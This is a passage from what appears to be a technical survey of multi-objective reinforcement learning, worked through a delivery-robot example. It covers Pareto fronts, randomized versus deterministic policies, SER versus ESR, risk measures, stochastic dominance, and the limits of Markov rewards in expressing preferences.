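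Grand-Clément gives a minimal version of this rule. An agent has two actions and does not know which of two reward functions applies. One gives 1 for the first action, and the other gives 1 for the second. Either deterministic policy earns nothing in the worst case, while choosing each action half the time earns half of the maximum under either reward function. When the environment and the possible reward functions are known, a linear program finds the best mix. It maximizes a number t, subject to the flow constraints and to t being no larger than the expected return under any of the reward functions. For the delivery robot, the solution is t = 5 at p = ½.

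### The same weights for a whole edge

So weights can reach the whole front if the agent may randomize. They are still a poor way to choose a point on it. At w = 0.5, every mix of routes A and C has the same score:

0.5 · 10p + 0.5 · 10(1 − p) = 5, whatever p is.

A user who wants p = ½ cannot specify it through the weights. Given w = 0.5, an optimizer may return any p from 0 to 1, inclusive.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem has this problem. Almost all weights select corners, as they did in the tests by Kubo and colleagues. A designer does not know in advance which weights are exceptions, and a tiny numerical error in one of them makes the agent choose a corner. In the table, the only useful weights are exactly 1/6 and 1/2, and a slight shift around 1/2 changes both returns by 6.

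Another obstacle is that most of the learning methods favor deterministic policies. Agents built on successor features or the forward-backward method act greedily, so when two actions tie, the tie-breaking rule, not the user, determines which one the agent takes.

Lu and colleagues propose rounding off the front by adding a bonus to every objective at each step. The bonus is α times the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. They prove that this makes the front strictly curved, so each weight setting has exactly one best outcome, which shifts gradually as the weights change.

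For the delivery robot, the best policy then takes each route with probability proportional to exp(score / α). With α = 1, it averages about (4.8, 4.8) at w = 0.5 and about (5.3, 4.4) at w = 0.51. The user can now adjust the average by changing w, but the robot delivers fewer crates because the bonus also makes it take route B on 16% of its runs. With α = 0.1, it loses almost no crates this way, but at w = 0.51 it already takes route A 88% of the time.

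The same trade-off appears in training. Lu and colleagues tested their algorithm, CAPQL, on four simulated robots, where it earned more than earlier methods based on weighted sums and varied less between training runs. On a one-legged hopping robot, larger values of α made learning faster and more stable, but the largest, 0.8, lowered final performance. They restricted the weights to within 22.5 degrees of equal weighting, so the tests did not cover users with lopsided preferences.

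Qiu and colleagues prefer to replace the weighted sum with Chebyshev scalarization. For the delivery robot, with weight λ on food and 1 − λ on water, the weighted shortfalls from the best achievable totals are

λ · 10(1 − p) and (1 − λ) · 10p.

The larger of the two weighted shortfalls is smallest when they are equal, at p = λ. A user who sends λ = 0.7 gets (7, 3) on average, and each point on the edge has its own value of λ. If the robot must be deterministic, λ = 0.5 selects route B. Qiu and colleagues developed algorithms that can explore an environment once, before anyone states a preference, and then compute a policy for each preference without further exploration. These algorithms work only for random policies, and finding efficient algorithms for deterministic policies remains an open question. An agent that only takes weights for successor features cannot minimize the largest shortfall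 directly, because it is not a weighted sum.

The user of such an agent can still do the mixing by hand. Before each run, the user could toss a coin to choose between w = 0.9 and w = 0.1, and the robot's outcomes would average (5, 5) without further training. But the user has to know the outcomes at both corners and work out the proportions. This is simple with two features, but with dozens, finding the corners that share the right face may be harder than training a policy for the goal.

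### When chance is ruled out

Some users cannot accept a random policy. Roijers and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where flipping a coin may be inappropriate or even unethical. Grand-Clément adds that leaving part of a decision to a random number generator is hard to justify to medical practitioners. Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*, give two more examples. In product design, every unit should have the same design, and in software, randomness makes failures harder to reproduce and therefore harder to debug.

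In these settings the dents return unless the agent can use memory instead of random choice. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example by White from 1982, with a single state and three actions that give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at every step. With γ = 0.9, always taking the third action yields (10, 10). Alternating between the first two yields about (15.8, 14.2) in every run, without any randomness. To alternate, the agent must remember which action it took last, so a policy that depends only on the state cannot do it. The delivery robot cannot alternate either, because each run contains only one decision.

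Delgrange and colleagues note that a deterministic agent may need an arbitrarily large amount of memory to match a random one. In their small example with two goals, a deterministic policy without memory can reach both goals with probability 0.7, or one goal for certain and the other never. If the policy can change its action after its first visit to a particular state, it can reach one goal for certain and the other with probability 0.8. Randomizing that first choice gives further compromises, such as probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9.

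Delgrange and colleagues proved that deciding whether a deterministic policy without memory can achieve a given trade-off is NP-complete even with only two objectives, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. Their proof builds an environment from a list of whole numbers. The agent first moves at random to one of several states, with probabilities proportional to the numbers, and in each state it chooses between two goals. A deterministic policy can reach the first goal with a specified probability only if some of the numbers add up to a specified total, and finding such a subset is a classic hard problem. An agent that may randomize can reach the first goal with any probability by choosing it with that probability in every state.

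Hard problems of this kind can sometimes be solved in practice. Delgrange and colleagues computed deterministic fronts for 13 benchmarks by adding integer variables to a linear program. Some of the benchmarks had tens of thousands of states, and they often had more than 10^10,000 deterministic policies. But the method requires a complete model of the environment, and an agent that has learned only successor features does not have one.

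## Does the user care about the average of many runs or about each run?

A coin toss between routes A and C can replace route B only if the user cares about the average over many runs. A user who scores outcomes with a weighted sum always cares about the average. If the user's preference is non-linear, they have to specify whether it applies to the average or to each run.

Let G be the vector of returns from one run, with one entry per objective. A utility function u turns such a vector into a single score. There are two ways to score a policy:

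- utility of the average: u(E[G])
- average of the utility: E[u(G)]

The literature calls the former scalarised expected returns (SER) and the latter expected scalarised returns (ESR). When u is a weighted sum, the two are equal because the weights factor out of the expectation. For the village's rule, u(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂), they can be far apart:

| Policy | Average outcome | Utility of the average | Average of the utility |
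|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Always C | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and C | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

A user who cares about averages should choose the coin toss, and a user who judges each run should choose route B.

Randomizing cannot help the second user, just as it cannot help an agent with a single reward. The convex coverage set is therefore enough for an agent that may randomize only when the user's preferences are about averages. Route B is the best choice for a user who judges each run, but no weights select it. The dent in the front and risk are the same problem here, because route B's advantage is that no run leaves the village without food or water, and this cannot be determined from expected returns.

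*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an almost identical example with outcomes (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), where utility is the sum of the logarithms of the two returns. Tossing a fair coin between the extremes gives average returns of (5, 5), which have the highest utility, log 25 compared with log 16 for the middle option. But each run of the coin toss has a utility of only log 9, so the middle option has the highest average utility.

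The order of the two operations also matters for users who like extremes. In *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021) compare two lotteries under the utility x₁² + x₂². One pays (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability, and the other pays (1, 3) nine times out of ten and (10, 2) otherwise. The first lottery scores higher if the utility is applied to the average payoff (18 against 12.02), but the second scores higher if the utility is calculated for each outcome and then averaged (19.4 against 19).

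### How many runs make an average?

Hayes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a power plant. If regulations cap its emissions over a year, daily variation does not matter and the operator should consider the average. If the plant pays a fine for every day above a limit, each day counts separately. A patient who will undergo a treatment only once is a common example of someone who should care about the outcome of each run.

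Many cases fall in between. Suppose the village can store its deliveries, so that only the smaller total after n runs matters. With a fresh coin toss before each run, the expected smaller total, divided by n, is 0 for one run, 2.5 for two and about 3.8 for ten. It first exceeds route B's 4 at n = 16, and approaches 5 as n grows. A village that can store fewer than 16 deliveries should therefore prefer route B to the coin toss. Two deliveries are enough to average 5 if the user can alternate strictly between A and C by changing the weights before each run.

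A preference can also apply to single steps. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, use exposure to toxic substances to show that all three timescales can matter at once. A large dose can cause harm within a day, smaller doses can add up over a month, and long-term exposure has effects of its own. Successor features can handle the daily effect if the designer adds the harm from each day's dose as another feature. They generally cannot handle the other two effects, because once the features are summed over time, the user can only weight the sums.

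In their simulation, an agent assigns three workers of different skill to three tasks for 30 days. The less skilled the worker, the higher the dose from a given task. The utility functions drop most steeply around a daily dose of 25 and a monthly total of 400:

- Judging each month separately, the agent rotated the workers and kept all of their totals near 400, although some daily doses were too high.
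- Judging the long-run average, it rotated the two more experienced workers and let the third exceed the monthly level.
- Judging each day, it mostly left workers on the tasks that suited their skills.
- With all three scores multiplied together, it put the least experienced worker on the most toxic task even more often than under the long-run average.

Mertens and colleagues take the last result as a sign that the employer needs more staff or better protection. The experiment is only a small illustration, with three random seeds and a different learning algorithm for each criterion, so some of the differences may come from the algorithms.

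Kim and colleagues used a single algorithm to compare the two main criteria in a simulated taxi that serves two groups of passengers. The agent that maximized the average utility served both groups in each episode. The agent that maximized the utility of the average served only one group per episode, but varied which one, so its service was balanced only across episodes. They also trained agents on objectives between the two, and one-sided episodes gradually replaced balanced ones as the objective moved towards the utility of the average. In a maze with three goals, maximizing the utility of the average gave higher average returns but a much larger spread.

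The taxi experiment also shows that an agent may need memory to serve a user who judges each run. After three trips for one group, the agent that maximized the average utility of its runs switched to the other group, while the agent concerned with average returns kept serving the first. Similarly, if the delivery robot had already delivered five crates of food in a run, route B would bring its totals to (9, 4) and route C to (5, 10), so it should now take route C. A policy that depends only on the robot's location cannot take those earlier deliveries into account.

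### Measures of risk

The spread of returns can matter even when there is only one reward. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) compare a policy that always returns 5 with one that returns 11 or 0 with equal probability. An agent that maximizes expected return chooses the second, which averages 5.5, but many people would choose the first.

Three common measures describe this kind of caution. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

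Var(G) = E[(G − E[G])²].

The variance is 0 for the sure return and 30.25 for the gamble. A user can subtract some multiple of the variance from the expected return, but this penalizes unusually good runs as much as bad ones. With a multiple of 1, the gamble scores 5.5 − 30.25 = −24.75, which is lower than the score of a policy that always returns 0, even though the gamble never returns less than 0.

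Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean return over the worst given fraction α of runs. For α = 0.5 it is 5 for the sure return and 0 for the gamble, since the worse half of the gamble's runs all return 0. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean. Between these values, the gamble's CVaR is

11 − 5.5/α,

which reaches 5 at α = 11/12. A user who looks at any smaller fraction of runs prefers the sure return.

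Entropic utility uses all the runs but gives bad ones more influence:

U_β(G) = (1/β) log E[exp(βG)].

A negative β expresses caution and a positive one a taste for risk. As β approaches 0, entropic utility approaches the mean, and as β goes to minus infinity, it approaches the worst possible return. For small β it is close to E[G] + (β/2) Var(G). With β = −0.2, the gamble is worth

−5 log(½ e^(−2.2) + ½) ≈ 2.94,

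so the user would exchange it for any sure return above 2.94. The sure return of 5 is still worth 5. The two options tie at a β of about −0.033, so a little caution is enough to change the choice.

| Measure | Always 5 | 11 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 5.5 |
| Variance | 0 | 30.25 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Entropic utility, β = −0.2 | 5 | 2.94 |

Entropic utility with a negative β ranks policies in the same order as the average of u(G) = −exp(βG), so it is a case of ESR, but CVaR and the variance penalty are not. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that ESR covers only properties of a distribution that are the expectation of some function of the outcome. If that function gives 11 a higher value than 0, ESR must rank the gamble above a sure 0. CVaR with α = 0.5 ranks them equally, and the variance penalty ranks the gamble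 lower.

We can describe other cautious users with a utility that rises more slowly as the return grows, such as the square root. The sure return then scores about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. Taking the square root of the reward at each step is not the same as taking the square root of the return, and Skalse and Abate prove that in general no reward function over states and actions reproduces such a preference.

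### Why averages cannot reveal the spread

An agent with only successor features cannot compute any of these risk measures, however accurate the features are. A small environment shows why. A fair coin first puts the agent in a state called heads, with a reward of 1, or tails, with a reward of 0. The agent then moves to a state called up, with a reward of 1, or down, with a reward of 0, and the run ends. There is no discounting. Consider two policies, one that goes up only after heads and one that goes up only after tails:

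| Policy | Return after heads | Return after tails | Mean | Variance | CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up after heads | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Up after tails | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under both policies, the agent visits each of the four states in half of its runs. The expected visits are identical, so for any reward function over states, the two policies have the same expected return. Non-linear functions of the expected visits cannot tell them apart either. A cautious user would nevertheless prefer the second policy. (Always going up would be better than both, but an agent with a fixed set of stored policies may not have that option.)

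The missing information is which visits occur in the same run. If X is the reward from the coin and Y the reward from the move, then

Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2 Cov(X, Y).

The first two terms are ¼ each under both policies. The covariance is ¼ if the agent goes up after heads and −¼ if it goes up after tails, so the variance is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Expected features add up the average of each part separately, so they don't capture the covariance.

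Recording actions as well as states would separate these two policies, because only one of them goes up from heads, but this does not work in general. If the agent first passes from heads or tails to a shared junction, where it chooses between up and down from memory, both policies visit the junction in every run and take each action there half the time. Even the expected counts of state-action pairs are then identical. To tell the policies apart, an agent needs the distribution of whole runs, which the distributional successor measure of Wiltzer and colleagues is meant to provide.

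### Which policies to keep when each run counts

If the user's preference is unknown during training, the agent has to store several policies. The Pareto front is a suitable set if the user cares about averages, but it can leave out the best policy for a user who judges each run. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a patient who wants a treatment to be both effective and comfortable and scores it by the product of the two. One treatment gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and the other always gives (0.45, 0.45). The first has the better average on both objectives, (0.5, 0.5), but its average utility is 0, compared with 0.2025 for the second.

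A safe rule for discarding policies has to compare whole distributions. With one objective, the standard tool is first-order stochastic dominance. Let F(z) be the probability that the return is at most z. A return X dominates a return Y if F_X(z) ≤ F_Y(z) for every z. Integration by parts then gives, for every increasing utility u,

E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)] = ∫ u′(z) (F_Y(z) − F_X(z)) dz ≥ 0.

Every user who prefers higher returns can therefore do without Y. Neither the sure 5 nor the gamble between 11 and 0 dominates the other, so the agent should keep both. The gamble is more likely to return 4 or less, but the sure 5 is more likely to return 10 or less.

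Hayes and colleagues extend the comparison to several objectives. They use F(v), the probability that every return is at most the corresponding entry of a vector v. One policy ESR-dominates another if its F is never higher and is lower for at least one v. The ESR set contains the policies that no other policy dominates. At v = (4, 4), F is 1 for route B and 0 for the coin toss between A and C. At v = (0, 10), F is 0 for route B and ½ for the coin toss. Neither dominates the other, so route B stays in the set.

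They tested the idea on problems in which each run is a single choice. In one, an agent recommends one of five vaccines, which differ in safety and effectiveness. Vaccine 3 has a better average than vaccine 1 on both safety (3.8 against 3.7) and effectiveness (3.5 against 1.85). But vaccine 3 has a safety score of 1 in a fifth of cases, while vaccine 1's safety score is never below 2. The ESR set contains both vaccines, while the Pareto front would contain only vaccine 3. The agent identified the correct set after about 120,000 trials.

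Röpke and colleagues use a slightly stricter rule called distributional dominance. It also requires that, on at least one objective taken alone, the better policy's return strictly dominates the other's. This guarantees that the dominated policy also has a worse average in the Pareto sense, so the undominated policies include the whole Pareto front. They also define a smaller set by removing policies that a random mixture of others dominates. On randomly generated environments with two objectives, the sets had these average sizes:

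| States in the environment | Undominated policies | Left after comparing with mixtures | On the Pareto front | On the convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.0 | 95.7% | 39.9% | 36.1% |
| 10 | 372.2 | 61.3% | 6.3% | 2.9% |
| 15 | 639.0 | 53.0% | 3.4% | 1.3% |

The convex hull contains the policies that a user can select by weighting the objectives. In the largest environments, it contained about one in 75 of the policies that might suit some user who judges each run. Finding the undominated policies took 17 hours on average, even though these environments had only 15 states and the algorithm merged similar policies to limit their number.

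### A gap in the dominance test

Both rules can discard the policy that the village needs. Suppose one policy delivers (11, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability, and another delivers (10, 10) or (0, 0) with equal probability. The first dominates the second under both definitions because it is never more likely to leave both totals low. But the first policy's smaller total is always 0, while the second policy's smaller total averages 5.

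This happens because the proofs in both papers assume that the utility function satisfies

∂²u / ∂x₁∂x₂ ≤ 0,

which means that having more food never makes extra water more valuable. Economists would call such goods substitutes. For the village they are complements, since extra water is useless without enough food. The patient's product utility also violates the condition, with a cross-derivative of 1, although neither treatment dominates the other in that example and so the rule discards neither. Hayes and colleagues define ESR dominance for all increasing utilities, but their theorem covers only those that meet this condition.

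The restriction is well known outside reinforcement learning. *Modularity Classes and Boundary Effects in Multivariate Stochastic Dominance* (2018) states it for two objectives, and *Tractable Relaxations of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR* (2026) finds that the utilities built from this kind of test always satisfy it. With several objectives, the test differs from another version that Hayes and colleagues treat as interchangeable with it, which compares the probabilities of Pareto-dominating each vector v. In the example above, the first policy is more likely to beat (0, 0) and the second is more likely to beat (5, 5), so neither dominates under this version. *Stochastic ordering in multivariate extremes* (2022) defines separate orders for the probability of being low on everything and the probability of being high on everything.

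The latter probability is the relevant one for the village. If returns are never negative,

E[min(G₁, G₂)] = ∫₀^∞ P(G₁ > t and G₂ > t) dt,

so a policy that is at least as likely to exceed every level t on both objectives is at least as good for the village.

A rule that is safe for every increasing utility must be stricter. *Stochastic Orderings of Multivariate Elliptical Distributions* (2019) calls the relation behind such a rule the usual stochastic order. It holds when the runs of two policies can be paired, with matching probabilities, so that one policy does at least as well on every objective in every pair. Every option that the agent discarded in Hayes and colleagues' two tests is also worse by this stricter standard, so the difference between the rules did not affect those results. An agent that used the stricter rule would discard fewer policies and have to store even more.

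### Random transitions and choices made state by state

Most of the agents described so far choose the best action separately in each state. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020) show in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that this can fail for non-linear preferences about averages when the environment is random, even if every estimate is exact.

In their example, called Space Traders, a ship takes goods to another planet and returns with the payment. For each leg it can take a safe indirect path, a faster direct path with pirates, or a teleporter that is instant but less reliable. If a leg fails, the run ends:

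| Action | Success, outward | Mean time, outward | Success, return | Mean time, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 100% | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 90% | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 85% | 0 |

The user wants the fastest deterministic policy that completes at least 88% of its missions. That policy goes out directly and returns indirectly. It succeeds 90% of the time and takes 5.5 + 0.9 · 10 = 14.5 on average.

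An agent that applies the user's rule in each state does not find this policy. At the second planet, it rules out the teleporter, whose success rate is below 88%, and chooses the direct path because it is faster than the indirect one. Given that return leg, going out directly would succeed only 0.9 · 0.9 = 81% of the time, and teleporting out would succeed even less often. The agent therefore takes the indirect path out. Its missions also succeed 90% of the time, but their average time is 19.9, so its policy is Pareto-dominated.

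The right choice at the second planet depends on how many missions fail before reaching it. The agent cannot learn this from what it has collected so far in the run, because every ship that arrives has the same success reward of zero. It would also have to consider the runs that ended earlier. The same problem would arise if a designer replaced the weighted sum in generalized policy improvement with a non-linear function of the successor features in each state.

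No choice of weights selects the best deterministic policy either, because it lies in a concave part of the front. A ship that chooses its outbound route at random, teleporting 65% of the time and taking the indirect path 35% of the time, and always returns indirectly beats that policy on both objectives. It succeeds 90.25% of the time, with an average time of 13.225. Applying the threshold to each run does not help, because a single mission either succeeds or fails, so only a policy that always succeeds would meet the threshold every time. The only such policy takes the indirect path both ways, with a time of 22.

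Vamplew and colleagues suggest several remedies. An agent could keep every potentially useful outcome at each state and choose among them at the start, but it would need a way to follow its chosen plan through random transitions. It could also plan with a model of the environment, or use policy search to adjust the whole policy at once, though policy search tends to produce stochastic policies. The follow-up paper *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) tests variations of Space Traders and finds that methods that solve the original can fail after small changes to the environment or the rewards.

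## Could a different reward function express the same preference?

A user who cannot get route B by weighting food and water could pay the robot for route B itself, with a reward of 1 for taking that route and 0 for any other. The robot would then take it. The trick works in every environment. For any deterministic policy π* that depends only on the state, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, give a reward that makes it the best one:

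r(s, a) = 1 if a = π*(s), and −1 otherwise.

A Markov reward, a single number that depends only on the latest step, can select a policy even deep in a non-convex region of a Pareto front, but the user must already know which action that policy takes in each state. In Space Traders, the user would have to work out that the ship should take the direct path out and the indirect path back before writing a reward that makes it do so.

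Some goals can't be expressed by any Markov reward. Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward always gives each state a set of allowed actions, and that any policy choosing only from these sets is optimal. "Always go in the same direction" is one such goal, because if always going left and always going right are both optimal, so is switching between them. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with two states and two actions, where the user accepts only the two policies that act differently in the two states. It also gives polynomial-time algorithms that construct a reward for a given task and environment, or establish that none exists. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that several rewards, each with a threshold, can single out any set of deterministic policies apart from degenerate cases.

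### Ranking every policy

Skalse and Abate want a reward that ranks all policies as the user would, not just one that has the right best policy. In a complex environment an agent rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also correctly rank the policies it does find. This always matters for an agent that chooses among stored policies, because the best policy may not be among them.

Their first theorem starts with k reward functions R₁, …, R_k and a user who ranks policies, including random ones, by some rule that uses only the k expected returns J₁, …, J_k. Suppose that some Markov reward produces the same ranking in the same environment with the same discount factor. Then a weighted sum of the original rewards produces it too:

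R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + w_kR_k(s, a).

A user whose rule is not equivalent to a weighted sum therefore gains nothing by looking for a cleverer reward.

The proof uses the occupancy measure μ. The expected return under any reward is linear in μ. If two policies have the same J₁, …, J_k, the user ranks them equally, so the new reward must give them the same expected return. Any change in μ that leaves all the Jᵢ unchanged thus leaves the new return unchanged as well. A linear function with this property is a weighted sum of the Jᵢ, apart from a constant that affects no ranking. (Skalse and Abate describe the achievable occupancy measures as an open set. This is not quite right, since the polytope includes its boundary, but the argument needs only a point in the interior.)

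The reward for taking route B looks like a counterexample. However, for every mix of the three routes,

probability of route B = 5 − ½ (average food + average water),

so this reward ranks policies exactly as equal negative weights do. The equivalence ends if the robot can also stay at home and deliver nothing. Negative weights would then keep it at home, while the reward for route B would still send it along route B. The theorem no longer applies to this ranking because averages no longer determine it. Route B averages (4, 4), and so does a policy that takes route A 40% of the time, takes route C 40% of the time and otherwise stays at home.

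The theorem does apply when the village uses its rule to judge averages. The village prefers the coin toss to both route A and route C, and no reward function can reproduce this preference because the expected return of a mix of routes never exceeds that of the better route.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The result has a counterpart in social choice theory, which studies how to combine the preferences of individuals into a collective one. In 1955 John Harsanyi considered a group that, like each of its members, ranks lotteries by expected utility. He proved that if the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. In Skalse and Abate's theorem, objectives take the place of people and runs take the place of outcomes. Their theorem does not simply follow from his, because Harsanyi assumed finitely many outcomes and considered every lottery over them,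 while Skalse and Abate allow infinitely many runs and consider only the lotteries that some policy can produce.

Which assumption the village rejects depends on how it scores a lottery. If it takes the smaller of the two averages, it does not rank lotteries by expected utility. If it averages the smaller total over runs, it does rank them by expected utility, but it is not always indifferent between lotteries that are equally good on each objective. It prefers route B to the mix with the same averages, because in most runs of that mix it lacks either food or water, and in the rest it lacks both.

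### Priorities, worst cases and thresholds

Skalse and Abate use the theorem to rule out Markov rewards for several common ways of ranking policies:

- by priority, with food first and water only to break ties
- by the worst objective, as the village does
- by the number of objectives that reach a set threshold
- by one objective among the policies that meet a threshold on another, as in Space Traders

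The exceptions are degenerate, such as a threshold that every policy meets.

For the delivery robot, a weighted sum of food and water can select the priority rule's best policy but can't reproduce its ranking of all policies. The rule ranks a policy that averages (5, 3.3) above one that averages (4.99, 5.01). With a weight of 1 on food, this requires a weight on water below about 0.006. Pairs with closer food totals require even smaller weights, and a weight of zero would not break ties in food. The best policy is route A, which any non-negative weight on water below 1 selects. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, a small enough weight on the lower priority selects the best policy, but the designer has to know how small that weight must be.

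In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) defend priority orders for safety, where a user may consider any chance of a critical failure worse than any safe outcome. They prove that, under a condition similar to discounting, an agent with such a goal still has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the state. A goal with a threshold on an average may instead require the agent to choose randomly. They acknowledge that strict priorities may be uncommon in practice, and that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

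### Bending the return

A cautious user might hope to keep a single objective and change its scale, so that large returns count for less. Skalse and Abate's second theorem concerns two reward functions with a discount factor of at least 0.5. If their returns G₁ and G₂ put all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, then

G₁ = b·G₂ + a, for some constant a and some positive b.

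This excludes the standard utility functions for modeling risk aversion, which are the exponential, the logarithm, the quadratic, and powers such as the square root.

A small case shows why. Suppose that three states pay 0, 4 and 10 per step, and γ = 0.5. An agent that always stays in the middle state has a return of 8. Another agent visits the best state at steps 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11 and so on, and spends all other steps in the worst one. The best state accounts for 0.4 of its discounted time, so its return is also 8. Someone who cares about the square root of the return is indifferent between the two runs, and a new reward r′ for this person has to preserve the tie:

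r′(middle) = 0.6 r′(worst) + 0.4 r′(best).

If the worst state's reward is still 0 and the best state's is still 10, the middle state's must again be 4. Taking the square root of each step's reward would give 0, 2 and 3.16, and the agent would no longer be indifferent between staying in the middle state and spending 40% of its discounted time in the best state and 60% in the worst. When γ is at least 0.5, an agent can split its discounted time between two states in any proportion, so its preferences fix every intermediate reward in the same way.

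Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs its condition on γ, but the theorem cannot hold for every discount factor. With γ = 0.1, the rewards (0, 4, 10) and (0, 5, 10) rank all sequences the same way, because the first step at which two sequences differ outweighs everything after it. Yet neither reward is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. This matters little in practice, where γ is usually at least 0.9.

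They explain both theorems by noting that a Markov reward always has an optimal policy that depends only on the state, while other goals may require the agent to consider what it has already earned. This explanation fits risk well. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent like the one that goes up or down after heads or tails. If it maximizes the mean minus λ times the variance, always going up scores 1.5 − 0.25λ and going up only after tails scores 1, so going up only after tails is best when λ is above 2. If heads and tails lead to the same junction, where the agent chooses, no Markov reward can single out this policy. The explanation fits goals about averages less well, because random policies that depend only on the state can produce every achievable average. Markov rewards can't express those goals because expected return is linear in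 the occupancy measure.

### Rewards for one environment

The second theorem covers all conceivable sequences, even those that cannot occur in the user's environment. Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state and there is no more reward once a branch ends. In these environments, the designer can turn the return into any function of itself by adjusting the final rewards.

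The delivery robot's single decision is such a tree. If the village judges each run, the user can assign a reward of 0 to routes A and C and 4 to route B, and this ranks every policy correctly, including random ones. But suppose the robot makes two deliveries in a run and the village can store the first. Route A followed by route C is then worth 10, while repeating either route is worth 0. No fixed rewards for the routes give these totals, because routes A and C would each need a reward of 0, and then A followed by C would also total 0.

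Skalse and Abate give such exceptions little weight because constructing the reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the result may not work in another one. They raise the same objection to Markov rewards for what they call modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do, such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". In a known environment, a designer can penalize every state from which the agent can't return, but they would have to identify those states again for a new environment.

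These objections are weaker for a pretrained agent, because it has learned about one environment and would need retraining for another anyway. A forward-backward agent can estimate how much time it would spend in the start state if it tried to return there, which could help the designer write the list. Size is a greater obstacle. With ten deliveries in a run, the robot's tree has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 branches. These lead to only 66 different pairs of food and water totals, so treating the running totals as part of the agent's state is far more efficient.

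### When is a reward enough?

Researchers have also approached the question from the opposite direction, by asking which properties a preference must have for a reward to express it. They begin with four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to justify expected utility:

- Completeness: the user can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
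- Continuity: if one lottery is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mix of the best and worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

Bowling and colleagues show that these four are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history h of the run. The reward for a step t is then the amount by which that step raises the utility of the run:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

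For the village that can store a delivery, the robot earns 0 for taking route A first and 10 for then taking route C. The payments always add up to the smaller total.

A Markov reward requires another axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. If the same step comes before two different futures, the difference in their utilities must shrink by a factor that depends only on that step. They proved that a preference satisfies all five axioms exactly when

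u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

and checked the proof by computer. The village breaks the fifth axiom. Routes A and C are equally good on their own, but after route A they differ by 10, and no factor turns a difference of 0 into 10.

If the village judges routes by their averages, its preferences violate independence. It prefers route B, which averages (4, 4), to route A, which averages (10, 0). But an equal mix of B and C averages (2, 7), an equal mix of A and C averages (5, 5), and the village prefers the mix with A. Someone who wants as much food as possible while averaging at least two crates of water reverses their preference in the same way. A reward that depends on history does not help, because its expected value still changes linearly with the probabilities the robot uses to mix policies.

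| Preference | Axiom it breaks | Can a history-dependent reward rank all policies correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | none | yes, and a Markov reward is enough |
| Average of a non-linear utility | temporal γ-indifference | yes |
| Non-linear utility of the average | independence | no |
| Variance penalty or CVaR | independence | no |
| Strict priority order | continuity | no |

Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure in their variance example to the fifth axiom and note that a richer state can overcome it. With a richer state, a reward function can produce the same best policy, but it still can't reproduce the full ranking, because the variance penalty violates independence. The penalty ranks a sure 11 above a sure 0, but it can rank a gamble between 11 and 0 below a sure 0.

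Earlier work differs mainly in how it treats time. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, considers an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths and can jump down but not climb back up. The low path has a utility of 100, the middle one 0 and the high one 50. With a fixed discount factor of γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit several plausible walks rank two of the paths in the wrong order, and no other fixed discount factor works either. Pitis derives a discount factor that depends on the state and action and can exceed 1. He also proves that a reward with a fixed discount factor can still give the best policy its correct utility, with wrong values only for worse policies. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach a similar form from a simpler axiom, that the past never changes which future is better. A stronger axiom, additivity, removes the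 discount multipliers and leaves a plain sum of rewards.

Even a sum of objectives with different discount factors may not have a Markov reward, as the title of *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) indicates. If γ = 0.9 for food and γ = 0.5 for water, a crate of food and a crate of water count equally at the start, but three steps later a crate of food counts almost six times as much as a crate of water. The best choice in a given state can therefore depend on when the agent reaches it.

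### The debate over scalar rewards

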